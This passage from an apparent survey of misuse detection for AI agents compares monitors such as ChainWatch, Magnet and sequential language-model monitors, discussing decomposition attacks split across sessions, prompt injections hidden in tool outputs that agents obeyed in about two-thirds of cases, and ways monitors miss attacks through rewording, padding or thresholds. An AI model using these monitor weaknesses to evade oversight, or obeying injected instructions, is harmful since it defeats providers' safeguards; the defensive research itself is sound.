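The monitor turns each call into 20 numbers. Five give the type of action: reading, writing, executing, using the network or changing a configuration. One scores how sensitive the call's parameters are, four track where data is flowing and three record timing. The remaining seven indicate warning signs in the tool's response, such as embedded instructions or a tool definition that has changed since the last call. A hidden Markov model then assigns the call to a stage.

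Five rules check the last ten calls for suspicious patterns. Narayan and colleagues chose ten because the documented attacks they studied took between four and seven calls.

| Rule | Pattern | Response |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Reconnaissance followed directly by access to sensitive data | Warning |
| R2 | Sensitive data flows involving two or more servers | Warning |
| R3 | Data read at a late stage, then sent over the network within five calls | Block |
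| R4 | A jump of two or more stages | Warning |
| R5 | A configuration change at stage 4 or later | Block |

In one of their scenarios, an attacker with access to a banking agent wants to move someone else's money to his own account. The agent checks the balance (stage 1), lists the existing payees (stage 2), adds a new payee (stage 4) and transfers the money (stage 6). According to Narayan and colleagues, R4 would give a warning at the third call, because the stage has jumped from 2 to 4, and R3 would block the fourth call.

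The second of those claims does not match the rule. R3 requires the agent to read data at a late stage, but in this scenario it reads only at stages 1 and 2, and adding a payee is a write. The transfer does trigger R4 again, because the stage jumps from 4 to 6, but R4 only warns a human reviewer, so the money could be gone before anyone looked. Two of the other scenarios, which involve stolen passwords and private code, do fit R3. The mismatch would be easy to fix, but running the system would have exposed it.

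A harder problem is that an honest customer paying a new plumber would make the same four calls in the same order. Whether the payment is fraud depends on who owns the new account and whether the customer wanted to pay, and the sequence of stages shows neither.

The hidden Markov model doesn't help separate attacks from normal use, because all six of its states are stages of an attack. Even an innocent session has to be placed somewhere in the kill chain, presumably in reconnaissance or trust building most of the time. Only the five rules can therefore make the distinction, and the model may make one of them, R4, less effective. R4 depends on seeing jumps between stages, but the model gives jumps of more than two stages a low probability, so its labels will tend not to contain them. Two of the scenarios contain a jump of three stages.

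Narayan and colleagues call ChainWatch a design specification. They traced all five scenarios by hand with illustrative feature values. They have no trained model, so they could not measure recall or a false-positive rate. They expect R2 to raise false alarms in companies whose normal work involves several services.

ChainWatch also covers more than misuse by users. In some of its scenarios, the user is the victim of instructions hidden in something the agent reads, or of a tool whose definition changed after the user approved it. An alert in those cases means that the session is dangerous, and a provider that banned the user would be punishing the wrong person.

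### The data a sequence model needs

If every call in a collection of sessions has a correct stage label, estimating the transition probabilities is mostly counting. The estimate of aᵢⱼ is the number of times stage j followed stage i, divided by the number of times any stage followed stage i. Each stage's emission probabilities come from the features of the calls with that label.

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of counting to agents that might cause accidents. In one household example, the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off, and 31 of the 184 recorded transitions from that state led to the stove being on, a probability of about 17%. The monitor uses the resulting Markov chain to estimate the probability that the agent will stay safe, and intervenes when that probability gets too low. In household tasks, prompting the agent to reconsider reduced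 unsafe behaviour by 65%, while the agent completed 80% as many tasks as it did without the monitor. A chain learned from agents' behaviour can therefore be useful, but an attacker, unlike these agents, has a reason to avoid the monitor.

Wang and colleagues also add a small amount to the count of every transition that is possible in principle, including those that never occurred in their data. A misuse detector would need this adjustment even more, because if its attack model gave some transition a probability of zero, the detector would treat any attacker who made that transition as certainly innocent.

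*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) explains how to fit a hidden Markov model without labels, using the forward-backward algorithm, also known as Baum-Welch. The algorithm alternates between guessing the hidden states and re-estimating the probabilities. It finds states that explain the data well, but they may not correspond to "escalation" or any other stage the designer had in mind. Someone would still have to label at least a sample of sessions to check.

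To fit and test something like ChainWatch, researchers would need:

- complete attack sessions with a stage label on every call, including attacks that failed or that the attacker abandoned
- complete harmless sessions, especially ones that resemble attacks, such as authorised security tests and payments to new people
- labels from more than one person, to show whether people agree on where one stage ends and the next begins
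- separate attackers for training and testing, so that the model cannot succeed by memorising one person's habits

Narayan and colleagues found no benchmark with the labelled attack sessions they needed, and plan to start with MCP-SafetyBench, a set of tests in which agents use real MCP servers over several turns. The way researchers collect the attacks will matter as much as the number. If they ask testers to act out the six stages, the model will learn that attackers follow the six stages, and it will do well on any test made the same way. Testers need to be free to pursue the goal however they like, with the stage labels added afterwards.

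## Detectors that count steps in any order

A sequence detector works only if attackers go through their steps in a recognisable order. A detector can avoid relying on order by keeping a list of the steps each user has taken and raising an alarm when the list covers enough of an attack. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) describes a detector of this kind and compares it with two others.

### How Magnet builds the inventory

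Experts first list the attacks they worry about and break each one into the capabilities an attacker would need. A capability here is something concrete that a session produced, such as working code or a draft message, that the attacker can combine with output from other sessions. Each capability corresponds to a completed step.

Magnet then does the following:

1. A language model reads what the assistant produced in one session, but not what the user wrote.
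2. For each step on the experts' list, the model records a 1 if the session produced it and a 0 if not. The result is a row of ones and zeros, or vector, vⱼ for session j.
3. Magnet merges the user's vectors with a bitwise OR, V = v₁ ∨ v₂ ∨ … ∨ vₙ. Each position in V is 1 if at least one session has a 1 there.
4. For each attack, Magnet works out what fraction of the required steps V contains, and flags the user if any fraction reaches a set threshold.

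Suppose a phishing attacker writes the message first, then looks for targets and revises the message, and finally prepares a malicious attachment. His three sessions give these vectors:

| | R: find targets | M: write message | P: build page | H: host page | A: prepare attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Session 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Session 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
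| Inventory V | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The inventory contains three of the five steps, and would contain the same three if the sessions had come in any other order. M appears in two sessions but counts once, because 1 OR 1 is 1. A fourth session about holiday plans would add five zeros and leave the inventory unchanged, because OR with 0 leaves every value the same. If Magnet averaged the sessions instead, the attacker could lower his score by adding unrelated sessions.

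Mistaken marks are as permanent as correct ones. Suppose the language model wrongly marks each step in 0.5% of harmless sessions, with errors independent across steps and sessions. After 200 sessions, a harmless user has a 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63% chance of having any particular mark, and about a 74% chance of having at least three of the five. An error rate that seems negligible in one session can therefore get most heavy users flagged, unless marks expire or someone checks them.

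### What users obtain and what they say they intend

Isak and Dressman chose to track outputs because a user can give any reason for a request and a monitor usually can't check it. In their phishing attack, every request came with an innocent explanation, but the outputs fitted together into something an attacker could use. Outputs are harder to disguise because the attacker needs them to work.

They recommend keeping intent as a separate signal, so that each organisation can decide how much weight to give it. A combined score would hide the difference between a user who says something alarming but gets nothing and one who sounds harmless but gets most of what an attack requires.

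Some evidence from Pramod and colleagues supports the focus on outputs. Their monitor that read everything so far judged the combined intent of the tasks. Another monitor read the same transcripts but judged only the agent's current action, and it did almost as well on decomposed tasks, with an AUC of 0.952 against 0.960. On attacks in which a tool's output contained hidden instructions, the monitor that judged actions scored 0.985, while the one that judged intent scored 0.521, barely better than chance.

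*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) takes the opposite approach. Its detector searches past requests for ones that seem to share a hidden goal, even if they look dissimilar, and classifies them together. It infers intent from the pattern of requests, so it doesn't have to rely on what the user says.

Tracking outputs should also mean that a refused request doesn't count as a step, since the user got nothing from it. Language models don't reliably make this distinction. Pramod and colleagues took harmful transcripts and replaced the agent's first harmful action with a refusal. Most of the models they tested as monitors still flagged between 28% and 48% of these transcripts, even when told to judge only the agent's actions. Magnet's model may do better because its task is narrower, but refusals often mention what was requested, so it could still count some of them by mistake.

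Someone who asks outright for a phishing kit and is refused has told the provider a lot about himself, but his inventory stays empty. This is a good reason to record intent alongside the inventory.

The main objection to relying on outputs is that many legitimate users obtain the same components. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* by splitting 91 harmful programming tasks into 365 operations and generating 11,393 harmless requests for the same operations. Five of the eight detectors they scored could distinguish requests for the operations from ordinary traffic, with AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99. None could reliably distinguish an attacker's request from a harmless request for the same operation, with AUCs of 0.49 to 0.54 after the researchers removed a template that had made the harmless requests recognizable.

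Sun and colleagues also tried an inventory that recorded without error which operation each request provided. It pooled all users, and it had to deny about 22% of the harmless requests for those operations to stop every attack. Magnet keeps a separate inventory for each user, which should cause far fewer false alarms because most people who want one component of an attack don't need the rest.

An inventory can pick out users who deserve a closer look, but it can't establish what they plan to do. A company that tests its staff with imitation phishing emails needs targets, a message, a page and somewhere to host it, so its inventory would look the same as an attacker's. The difference is whether the people running the test have permission, which neither their prompts nor the model's outputs can prove. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) found a comparable pattern among skills, which are add-ons for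 agents. Of 6,309 listings, 4,431 had at least one elevated capability, but only 338 got a verdict other than benign.

### The main test

Isak and Dressman generated attacks in two areas, phishing and an improvised weapon. An expert split each goal into steps, and a program gave each step to a new pair of models, one playing the attacker and the other the assistant. An output passed from one pair to the next only if a later step needed it. For comparison, Isak and Dressman put all the steps in one prompt, or in successive messages of one conversation.

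They ran each combination of nine assistant models, two goals and three methods 20 times, for 1,080 runs in all. A language model marked each result against a list of components, and a run counted as a success if the result had at least half of them. On average, 18.7% of attacks succeeded in a single prompt, 26% in one conversation and 37.4% across separate sessions. But splitting the work made no meaningful difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.4.

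The detection test used 336 scenarios. The harmless ones were a mixture of real ChatGPT conversations from a public collection, WildChat-1M, and attacks that had failed. Isak and Dressman compared three detectors, all using Gemini 3.5 Flash and the same expert list:

- The first judged each session separately.
- The second kept a compressed history, consisting of the 20 messages most similar to descriptions of the listed attacks, and asked the model for one verdict on all of them.
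- The third was Magnet.

They ranked the detectors by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The harmonic mean stays low if either rate is low, so a detector can't score well by flagging everyone or almost no one.

| Detector | Attacks caught | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate sessions | 75 | 3 | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% |
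| Compressed history | 121 | 7 | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% |
| Magnet | 126 | 6 | 95.5% | 75.0% | 84.0% |

The counts and Magnet's precision are calculated from the other published percentages, which are consistent with 168 attacks and 168 harmless scenarios.

The test gives good evidence for looking across sessions, because the two detectors that did so each caught at least 46 more attacks than the one that did not. It gives much weaker evidence that an inventory works better than a compressed history. Magnet caught only five more attacks than the compressed-history detector, and another sample of the same size could easily reverse that result. The compressed history may also have been too short. Isak and Dressman adapted it from *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) but kept only 20 fragments, while the reference version in that paper keeps 50.

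All three detectors' F1 scores stayed fairly steady when Isak and Dressman added harmless sessions. The researchers had expected such sessions to obscure the attack in a compressed history. Magnet did have a clearer advantage when they flooded the history with copies of an attacker's messages.

Some features of the test probably favoured Magnet. A run counted as an attack if it had produced enough components, and Magnet also works by counting components. The experts' list covered both goals in the test, so the test did not measure how well Magnet detects attacks that nobody has listed. Isak and Dressman accept that two areas are few, and that the 50% threshold for success and the equal weight of each component are conventions. They do not state what fraction of a list Magnet required before it flagged a user, although changing that fraction would change both its recall and its false alarms.

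The F1 scores also depend on half the scenarios being attacks, which is why Pramod and colleagues avoid F1. Magnet raised six false alarms on 168 harmless scenarios, a rate of 3.6%. If it kept that rate and its 75% recall on a service where one user in a thousand was an attacker, its precision would be about 2% and its F1 about 4%. The false-alarm rate might well be lower for ordinary users, because the harmless scenarios included failed attacks, which are easy to mistake for successful ones. But it might be higher for web developers and security staff, whom the test did not specifically include.

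### What a flat count loses

A flat count treats an attack as a list and measures how much of the list a user has. This works if the attacker needs everything on the list, but in the phishing tree they can choose either A or both P and H.

A user with {R, M, A} has completed the attack, while a user with {R, P, H} hasn't, because he has no message to send. Both have three of the five steps, so a flat count gives each of them 60%.

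No threshold solves this. If Magnet flags users only at 80%, it misses the completed attack. Lowering the threshold to 60% catches every completed attack but also flags all ten combinations of three steps, of which only {R, M, A} is enough for the attack. Of the 32 possible inventories, 16 reach 60%, and only 5 of those complete the attack.

A more thorough list can make the problem worse. If the experts added two more things a message could deliver, the list would grow to seven steps and {R, M, A} would fall from 60% to 43%, even though the attacker would be no further from his goal.

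A designer can avoid this by comparing the inventory V with each minimal set S₁, S₂, … in the tree and keeping the highest result:

score(V) = maxᵢ |V ∩ Sᵢ| / |Sᵢ|.

Here |V ∩ Sᵢ| is the number of steps in Sᵢ that the user has obtained, and |Sᵢ| is the number of steps in that set.

| Inventory | Flat count | Against {R, M, A} | Against {R, M, P, H} | Tree-based score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {R, M, A} | 3 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 4 | 100% |
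| {R, P, H} | 3 of 5 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 4 | 75% |

Only a completed attack scores 100%, and adding alternatives to the tree no longer lowers the scores of existing ones. Surplus steps rightly do not lower the score either. *Fuzzy quantitative attack tree analysis* (2024) notes that adding steps to an attack never makes it less successful.

This calculation is also more reliable than asking a language model whether a set of requests completes a task. When Sun and colleagues did this with small sets, the model reached an AUC of only 0.76. Catching every set that completed a task would have meant falsely flagging 48% of the sets that did not. With a tree, the model only has to mark individual steps, and a simple program works out whether they complete the task. The program still relies on correct marks and a correct tree.

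Scoring users against an attack tree dates back to at least 2005, when *Using Attack Trees to Identify Malicious Attacks from Authorized Insiders* proposed it for employees who attack a system using operations that their jobs allow. The method, by Ray and Poolsapassit, first removes the branches that a user has no means of carrying out. It then calculates n/m, where m is the least effort needed to reach the goal along the user's most advanced path and n is how much of that effort the user has completed. In one example, a user who has done 3 of 10 units of work scores 0.3. Ray and Poolsapassit ignored the order of operations because they wanted an early warning.

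Ray and Poolsapassit call this ratio the probability of an attack, but it measures only progress towards one, so an employee could score 0.3 through ordinary work. They also recognised that the score could never fall, even after an administrator had dealt with the threat. They had not yet built a prototype.

Their rule for OR nodes can also understate the danger, because it follows whichever branch the user has completed the largest fraction of. Suppose the login page took ten steps instead of two, and a user had R, M and one of the ten. The rule would follow the login-page branch and, counting one unit of effort per step, score the user 3 of 12. But the user needs only the attachment to complete the attack the other way, and already has 2 of the 3 steps in {R, M, A}. Comparing the inventory with every minimal set finds this shorter route.

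Very short sets need separate thresholds. *How hard can it be?* (2024) breaks down a campaign from MITRE's catalogue and finds three minimal sets for gaining initial access, two with one step and one with two. A user who obtained one step of the two-step set would score 50%, but that score would be very weak evidence of misuse if the step were dual-use.

### Weighting the steps

A tree-based score still counts a common step as much as a rare one. Many honest users ask for help writing a persuasive email, but very few ask for a malicious attachment, so a request for the attachment should raise the score more.

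Sun and colleagues show why rarity matters when a provider can't tell attackers from harmless users. The provider can stop a task by blocking any one of its operations for everyone, so it can pick the operation that the fewest harmless users request. In their data, each operation had between 10 and 53 harmless requests. Blocking the rarest operation in each of the 91 tasks would deny 17.5% of those requests. If every operation had been equally common, the figure would have been 24.9%. Stopping only the quarter of tasks that require the fewest denials would deny 2.2%. The counts reflect how many usable requests the researchers managed to generate, so they illustrate the principle but don't measure real demand.

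For a detector, a natural weight for step s is

wₛ = log(pₛ / qₛ),

where pₛ is the share of attackers who obtain the step and qₛ is the share of harmless users who do. Adding these weights is the same as multiplying the ratios, and if the steps are independent, the product shows how much the user's steps raise the odds that he is an attacker. The sum leaves out steps he hasn't obtained, since he may have got those elsewhere.

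Suppose half of all phishing attackers obtain each step, and harmless users obtain them at these invented rates:

| Step | Harmless users who obtain it | Ratio pₛ / qₛ |
|---|---|---|
| M: write message | 20% | 2.5 |
| H: host page | 10% | 5 |
| R: find targets | 5% | 10 |
| P: build page | 2% | 25 |
| A: prepare attachment | 0.2% | 250 |

The inventories {R, M, H}, {R, P, H} and {R, M, A} all have a flat count of three, but their combined ratios are 125, 1,250 and 6,250.

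Multiplying the ratios overstates the evidence if harmless users tend to obtain some steps together. If the steps were independent, only 0.2% of harmless users would obtain both P and H. But if everyone who builds a page also wants to host it, the true figure is 2%, and the product is ten times too large. The designer should then measure how often harmless users obtain both steps and give the pair a single weight.

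Rarity can't replace the tree, because it doesn't show whether a user has enough to carry out an attack. Step A alone has a ratio of 250, twice that of {R, M, H}, but someone with only a malicious attachment has no targets and no message. A designer could combine rarity with the tree by dividing the weight of the steps a user has in each minimal set by the total weight of that set. The score for a user with R and M, the two steps that both routes share, would then fall from 67% to 40%. The score for a user with {R, P, H} would rise from 75% to 89%, because the only missing step is one almost anyone can get.

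Weighting steps by rarity shifts false alarms from the general public to specialists. Security researchers are a small group who often need components that hardly anyone else requests, so a rare step that would be strong evidence against an average user can be weak evidence against a researcher. Comparing users with others in the same line of work would help, if the provider can verify what work they do.

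A provider can estimate qₛ from its own traffic, because nearly all its users are harmless. But it usually has too few confirmed attackers to estimate pₛ for each step. If it assumes the same pₛ for every step, as in this example, the weights differ only because some steps are rarer than others among harmless users.

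## Language models that judge a conversation as it unfolds

A step inventory can recognise only attacks that experts have already broken into steps. Another kind of monitor needs no inventory because it gives a language model the conversation so far, usually from a single session, and asks what the requests could accomplish together.

### The sequential monitor

*Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (Chen, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a simple monitor. Each time the user sends a request, a small language model reads all the requests so far and estimates the probability that together they serve a harmful goal. If the probability reaches a threshold, the monitor stops the agent's run.

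To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the threshold is 0.8 and a user is working through the phishing campaign. He first asks for the names of a company's finance staff, which a salesman might also want, and the monitor returns a probability of 0.1. He then asks for a message urging them to log in, and the probability rises to 0.4. When he asks for a copy of the company's login page, it reaches 0.9, and the monitor stops the run before the agent builds the page. The same request might have scored only 0.3 at the start of a conversation.

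If σₜ is the score at message t and θ is the threshold, the first flag comes at

t* = min{t : σₜ ≥ θ}.

A single high score is enough to stop a run, so a long harmless conversation gives the monitor more chances to make a mistake.

Pramod and colleagues reimplemented the prompts that Chen and colleagues had designed. There are five basic designs:

- The simplest asks whether the tasks together look malicious, and wants only a number in reply.
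- A second adds a list of categories of harm.
- A third adds eight examples of decomposed questions.
- A fourth adds eight examples of decomposed agent tasks, with reasons.
- A fifth asks for up to five guesses about the user's goal, each with a probability of harm, and uses the highest probability.

The first four also have a version that asks the model to reason before it answers, which makes nine prompts in all.

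### How many attacks it stopped

To test the monitor, Chen and colleagues built DecomposedHarm, a dataset of 4,634 tasks. It covers agent tasks, image generation and question answering, and each task has a version split into harmless-looking requests. The split attacks succeeded 87% of the time on average against GPT-4o.

The best lightweight monitor had a defence success rate of 93%. It did better than the ready-made safety filter Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, while reducing cost by 90% and delay by 50%. Chen and colleagues conclude that guarding against these attacks is "surprisingly easy" with such a monitor.

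The scoring rule makes the task easier than it sounds. Pramod and colleagues count a flag as a success if it comes at or before the request that makes the harmful goal achievable, so a monitor gets full credit for flagging the first request, when there may be almost no evidence. The deadline can also be late. In 60% of the transcripts where they could identify a harmful action, the agent took one before committing to the final goal.

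A defence rate also means little without a false-positive rate. Pramod and colleagues reran the nine prompts on the agent tasks with false positives capped at 10%. With Gemma 4 26B-A4B, an open-weight model from Google, the simplest prompt caught 94% of attacks, so the high detection rate holds up fairly well on that part of the dataset.

A designer can't assume that a prompt chosen for one model will suit another. Chen and colleagues had found that worked examples or reasoning helped small models, but on Gemma none of the four prompts with worked examples could meet the 10% cap. The model gave the maximum score to between 10% and 31% of harmless conversations, and no threshold can separate those from attacks with the same score. On another open-weight model, Qwen3.6 27B, two of the four prompts met the cap. The reimplementation was not an exact repeat, because it also showed tool outputs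 to the monitor and averaged five answers.

Chen and colleagues also mixed many unrelated tasks into the attacks and used automated red teaming, in which a program looks for ways past a defence. They report that the monitor remained robust. Pramod and colleagues ran a milder test, inserting a harmless request into about half the gaps between harmful ones. Recall fell by 1 to 5 percentage points on Gemma, and AUC barely changed. Their mixed transcripts averaged only 42 messages, so their test does not show how well a monitor would find an attack among hundreds of unrelated requests.

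### When a flag is useful

The benchmark by Pramod and colleagues measures both whether each monitor flags a conversation and when it first does so. Timing matters because stopping an agent after it has sent stolen data to an attacker does not bring the data back, while stopping it at the first vaguely odd request would interrupt many honest users.

The benchmark contains about 6,200 transcripts:

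- 1,165 come from the agent tasks in DecomposedHarm, and about half of these are harmful.
- 582 are harmful tasks with harmless requests mixed in.
- 1,644 begin as attacks but end with the agent refusing.
- 2,828 contain a prompt injection, in which text hidden in a tool's output tells the agent to do something the user never asked for. The agent obeys in about two-thirds of these and ignores the text in the rest.

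Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor configurations, made up of 14 prompted monitors and three versions of ready-made safety filters.

They define a harm window using three points in a transcript. E is the first message in which the agent commits to an action that is harmful in itself. O is the first message in which it commits to the attacker's final goal. X is the first tool call at or after O, which normally carries out that goal, or O itself if no call follows. The harm window is

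W = [E, X].

A first flag before E is early, and one after X is late.

Their main example has 72 messages, numbered 0 to 71. A user has the agent write a phishing email, send it to a company's staff, collect the passwords that come back, log in as an employee and send the company's financial information to an outside address. The agent writes the email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, commits to sending out the financial information at message 67 and does so at message 68. The window therefore runs from message 25 to message 68.

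A flag at message 14 counts as early because the labelling rules treat an unsent draft as preparation. That makes sense for an agent, since nobody has received the email yet. But if a chatbot wrote the same email, the attacker could copy it and send it himself, so the provider would want a flag at message 14. Magnet would also count the draft as a completed step. The harm window is more useful when defenders can still stop an agent from acting than when a model only produces text.

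The window boundaries are also uncertain. Claude Opus 5 chose the starting points without seeing the original labels. When GPT-5.6 Sol independently labelled 40 transcripts, it chose the same starting message in 27. The model that wrote the agent's side also knew the attacker's goal and sometimes acted on it before the user asked, so windows in real conversations might start later.

### Why a high AUC can hide bad timing

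Pramod and colleagues calculated AUC from the highest score any message in a transcript received, so it does not depend on where in the transcript a flag appears.

Suppose a monitor scores the phishing transcript 7 out of 10 at message 14, when the agent writes the email, and 9 at message 25, when it commits to sending it. The monitor never scores a harmless transcript above 3, so its AUC is 1. With a threshold of 6, the first flag comes at message 14, which is early. With a threshold of 8, it comes at message 25, inside the window. The monitor catches the attack with either threshold, and its AUC is the same.

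The early flags in the benchmark arose in much the same way. Pramod and colleagues set each threshold in advance using a tenth of the harmless transcripts, aiming for a 10% false-positive rate. This table shows where the first flag fell at those thresholds for six monitors running on Gemma. One of them calls the model once to pick out suspicious quotes, then again to score those quotes without the rest of the conversation.

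| What the monitor reads | What it judges | AUC | Early | In window | Late | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests and tool outputs | Intent | 0.945 | 90.6% | 2.6% | 1.2% | 5.6% |
| Whole conversation | Intent | 0.960 | 88.8% | 3.8% | 1.1% | 6.3% |
| Whole conversation | Agent's action | 0.952 | 74.0% | 21.4% | 0.6% | 4.0% |
| Whole conversation, with a simpler prompt | Agent's action | 0.911 | 58.7% | 34.2% | 0.3% | 6.8% |
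| Current message only | Agent's action | 0.904 | 43.5% | 33.4% | 1.4% | 21.6% |
| Quotes from the conversation | Agent's action | 0.953 | 52.0% | 37.8% | 1.9% | 8.3% |

The monitor with the highest AUC placed its first flag in the window for fewer than 4% of attacks. When a monitor's first flag fell outside the window, it was almost always too early.

Better thresholds would help somewhat. When Pramod and colleagues chose thresholds afterwards to maximise the share of flags in the window, the quote-based monitor reached 50% and the third monitor in the table reached 43%. A provider can't choose thresholds this way without labelled attacks similar to those it will face.

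These figures also understate the monitors' performance. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 flags that came more than one message early. Eighteen were on preparation, such as drafting a phishing message or a forged document. Two were on steps that were already harmful but had been labeled too late, and only one was a false alarm. When they counted flags up to 16 messages before the window as timely, every monitor in the table scored between 70% and 85%.

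Part of the gap between intent and action monitors also comes from where the benchmark places the window. The window always starts with a message from the agent, but the monitor in the second row scores the user's messages too, and often flags the request just before the window starts. Counting only its scores on the agent's messages raises its share from 3.8% to 16.1%, much closer to the equivalent action monitor's 21.4%.

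Whether an early flag is a mistake depends on what it triggers. If it sends the conversation to a reviewer, flagging at the drafting stage is useful. If it ends the run automatically, the provider needs to know how often harmless users reach the same stage, and results that count only attacks don't measure this.

### Judging the request or the action

The table compares monitors that judge what the conversation is about with monitors that judge what the agent is doing. An action monitor may still read the user's requests, but only to interpret the agent's latest action.

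Intent monitors do badly on prompt injections because every injection transcript contains the malicious text, even when the agent ignores it. The intent monitor in the second row of the table gave the maximum score to 63% of the injection transcripts in which the agent had behaved correctly. Pramod and colleagues confirmed the cause by adding the agent's messages to the simplest prompt from Chen and colleagues and changing its question to one about the agent's latest action. AUC on injections rose from 0.51 to 0.85 with Gemma and from 0.62 to 0.99 with Qwen3.6.

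Intent and action monitors show a similar difference on refusals. Nine of the ten models that ran the intent monitor gave the refusal itself an average score of at least 8 out of 10. A message declining to help with fraud mentions fraud, and the monitor apparently treats that as further evidence of harmful intent in the conversation. Action monitors almost never flagged the refusal. They flagged many of these transcripts, but nearly always for something the agent had done before refusing.

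Action monitors also seem harder to evade by rewording an attack. In a small test, Pramod and colleagues had a model reword recorded attacks while keeping the harmful actions in place. With both monitors set to the same threshold, the rewording hid 7 of 80 attacks from the intent monitor and 2 of 80 from the action monitor. A real attacker could change the actions too, so these results are weak evidence of how well either monitor would detect real attacks.

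Judging actions is probably the better default for an agent that reads emails or web pages, because it detects decomposition attacks almost as well and also covers injections. As with an inventory, the provider still needs a separate record of intent to notice malicious users whose requests the agent refused.

### Checking the whole plan before the agent starts

Some agent systems write a plan before they act. A model called an orchestrator divides the user's request into subtasks and gives them to other agents. *Semantic Intent Fragmentation* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) examines single requests that sound routine but lead the orchestrator to produce a plan that breaks company policy.

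In one example, an employee asks for live customer account data that board members can view on their personal devices. The plan has three subtasks: extract the records, reformat them and publish them to an outside service. Each subtask is ordinary office work, but together they send personal data outside the company without the required approval.

The Compositional Intent Verifier is a language model that checks the whole plan before any subtask runs. It labels the plan "safe", "unsafe" or "uncertain", and has to cite the policy clause the plan would break. Ahad and colleagues propose automatically rejecting any plan that the verifier labels unsafe with a confidence above 0.85, and sending borderline cases to a person.

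They report that the verifier, combined with fixed rules about where data may go, detected all ten confirmed attacks and raised no false alarms on eight harmless plans. The detection result is partly circular. An attack counted as confirmed only if the verifier had already called its plan unsafe, so the verifier could not miss one. The other four plans in the study did not count as confirmed attacks because the verifier was uncertain about them, even though a separate model had judged that they broke policy.

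The fixed rules are a more independent check because they were not part of the definition. They flagged nine of the ten plans and none of the harmless ones, but eight harmless plans are too few to establish a low false-positive rate. If the true rate were 31%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no false alarms in eight plans. The system would have responded automatically to only four of the ten plans, because the other six did not pass the 0.85 confidence level and would have needed a human decision.

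Ahad and colleagues claim to prove that no filter on single subtasks can close this gap. Their proof assumes that every subtask is safe when judged alone. But when they had a language model check individual subtasks for violations, it found a violation in each of the 14 plans, so a better judge of single subtasks might catch some of these attacks.

Reading the plan first still lets the verifier catch an attack before any of it is carried out. It helps less against a user who sends the pieces of an attack one at a time, because each plan covers only one piece. To catch this, the verifier would also have to read the user's earlier requests, as a sequential monitor does.

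### Inferred goals compared with expert lists

A language model that infers the user's goal can detect attacks that nobody has listed, as long as it knows enough to see where the requests lead. Phishing is easy enough to recognise this way. In a specialised field, an expert may know that several dull-looking tasks are the hard parts of a dangerous project when a small general model does not. Isak and Dressman's comparison cannot show whether inferring goals covers more attacks than using an expert list, because all three of their detectors used the same expert list.

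Adding broad categories of harm to a prompt does not seem to substitute for detailed steps. On Gemma, the prompt had an AUC of 0.937 on decomposition attacks with a list of categories and 0.945 without the list.

Results based on expert lists are easier to explain than those of a sequential monitor. Magnet can show, for example, that a user has obtained four of the five components of a particular attack, and a reviewer can check each one. A sequential monitor typically gives a score, perhaps with a few sentences of reasoning, and the reviewer has to work out which requests led to it. The two-stage monitor that picks out quotes is a useful compromise because the reviewer can look them up in the conversation. Requiring the model to cite a policy clause also gives the reviewer something specific to check.

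Consistency across models is a bigger problem for inferred goals. With Gemma as the underlying model, the quote-based monitor caught 92% of attacks and flagged 8% of harmless transcripts. With Qwen3.6 and a threshold set by the same procedure, it caught 54% and flagged 1.3%. A provider that replaces the model behind its monitor therefore has to set the threshold again.

Failures can also be hard to notice. With its default settings, Qwen3.6 used up its output allowance on reasoning before it gave a score, so the software recorded the lowest score every time. The monitor appeared to be running but had an AUC of 0.50. With reasoning turned off, the same prompt reached 0.97. The model that marks steps for Magnet could fail the same way.

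Cost depends on how much the monitor rereads. If a conversation has N messages of ℓ tokens each (a token is a word or part of one), a monitor that reads everything again after each message processes

ℓ(1 + 2 + … + N) = ℓN(N + 1) / 2

tokens. For 30 messages of 100 tokens, that is 46,500 tokens, compared with 3,000 for reading each message once. For 60 messages it is 183,000, compared with 6,000. The monitor that Chen and colleagues designed keeps this down by running only when a new input arrives and by leaving out the agent's replies. An inventory avoids most rereading because it keeps only a row of ones and zeros from each finished session.

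Using a small model saves more money. In the tests by Pramod and colleagues, a model with only 2 billion parameters reached an AUC of at least 0.90 on decomposition attacks when it read the whole conversation. Asking for longer reasoning was a poor use of money by comparison. On Qwen3.6, it made the monitor write 38 to 113 times as much text and slightly lowered AUC with all four prompts. On Gemma, it raised AUC by 0.01 to 0.04 but made the monitor write 49 to 80 times as much.

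An expert-written list costs less to run, but specialists have to spend time writing it and keeping it up to date. That effort is easiest to justify for a small number of severe, well-understood attacks. Nobody is likely to write one for every kind of fraud, so for most other misuse, inferring the goal is probably the only practical option.

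## Keeping evidence across sessions and accounts

A sequential monitor can reread one conversation after every message, but rereading all of a user's past requests soon takes too much compute. If each request takes about 1,000 tokens, as Brown and colleagues assume, a monitor would have to read 400,000 tokens to judge a user's next request against the previous 400 requests. A provider therefore has to choose what to keep, usually before it knows which requests will matter. It also has to decide which requests came from the same person, because a person can use several accounts or share one with others.

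### What each kind of record forgets

A provider has four main options:

- A window keeps the user's most recent requests. Each new request pushes out the oldest one, however suspicious it was.
- A buffer keeps the requests that looked most suspicious when they arrived. It forgets steps that looked harmless.
- A full log keeps everything, and a model reads it all at once. Nothing drops out until the log exceeds the model's input limit, but the model may overlook a few important requests among hundreds of others.
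- A step inventory keeps every step it has marked, however much harmless traffic follows, but leaves out anything that isn't on the experts' list.

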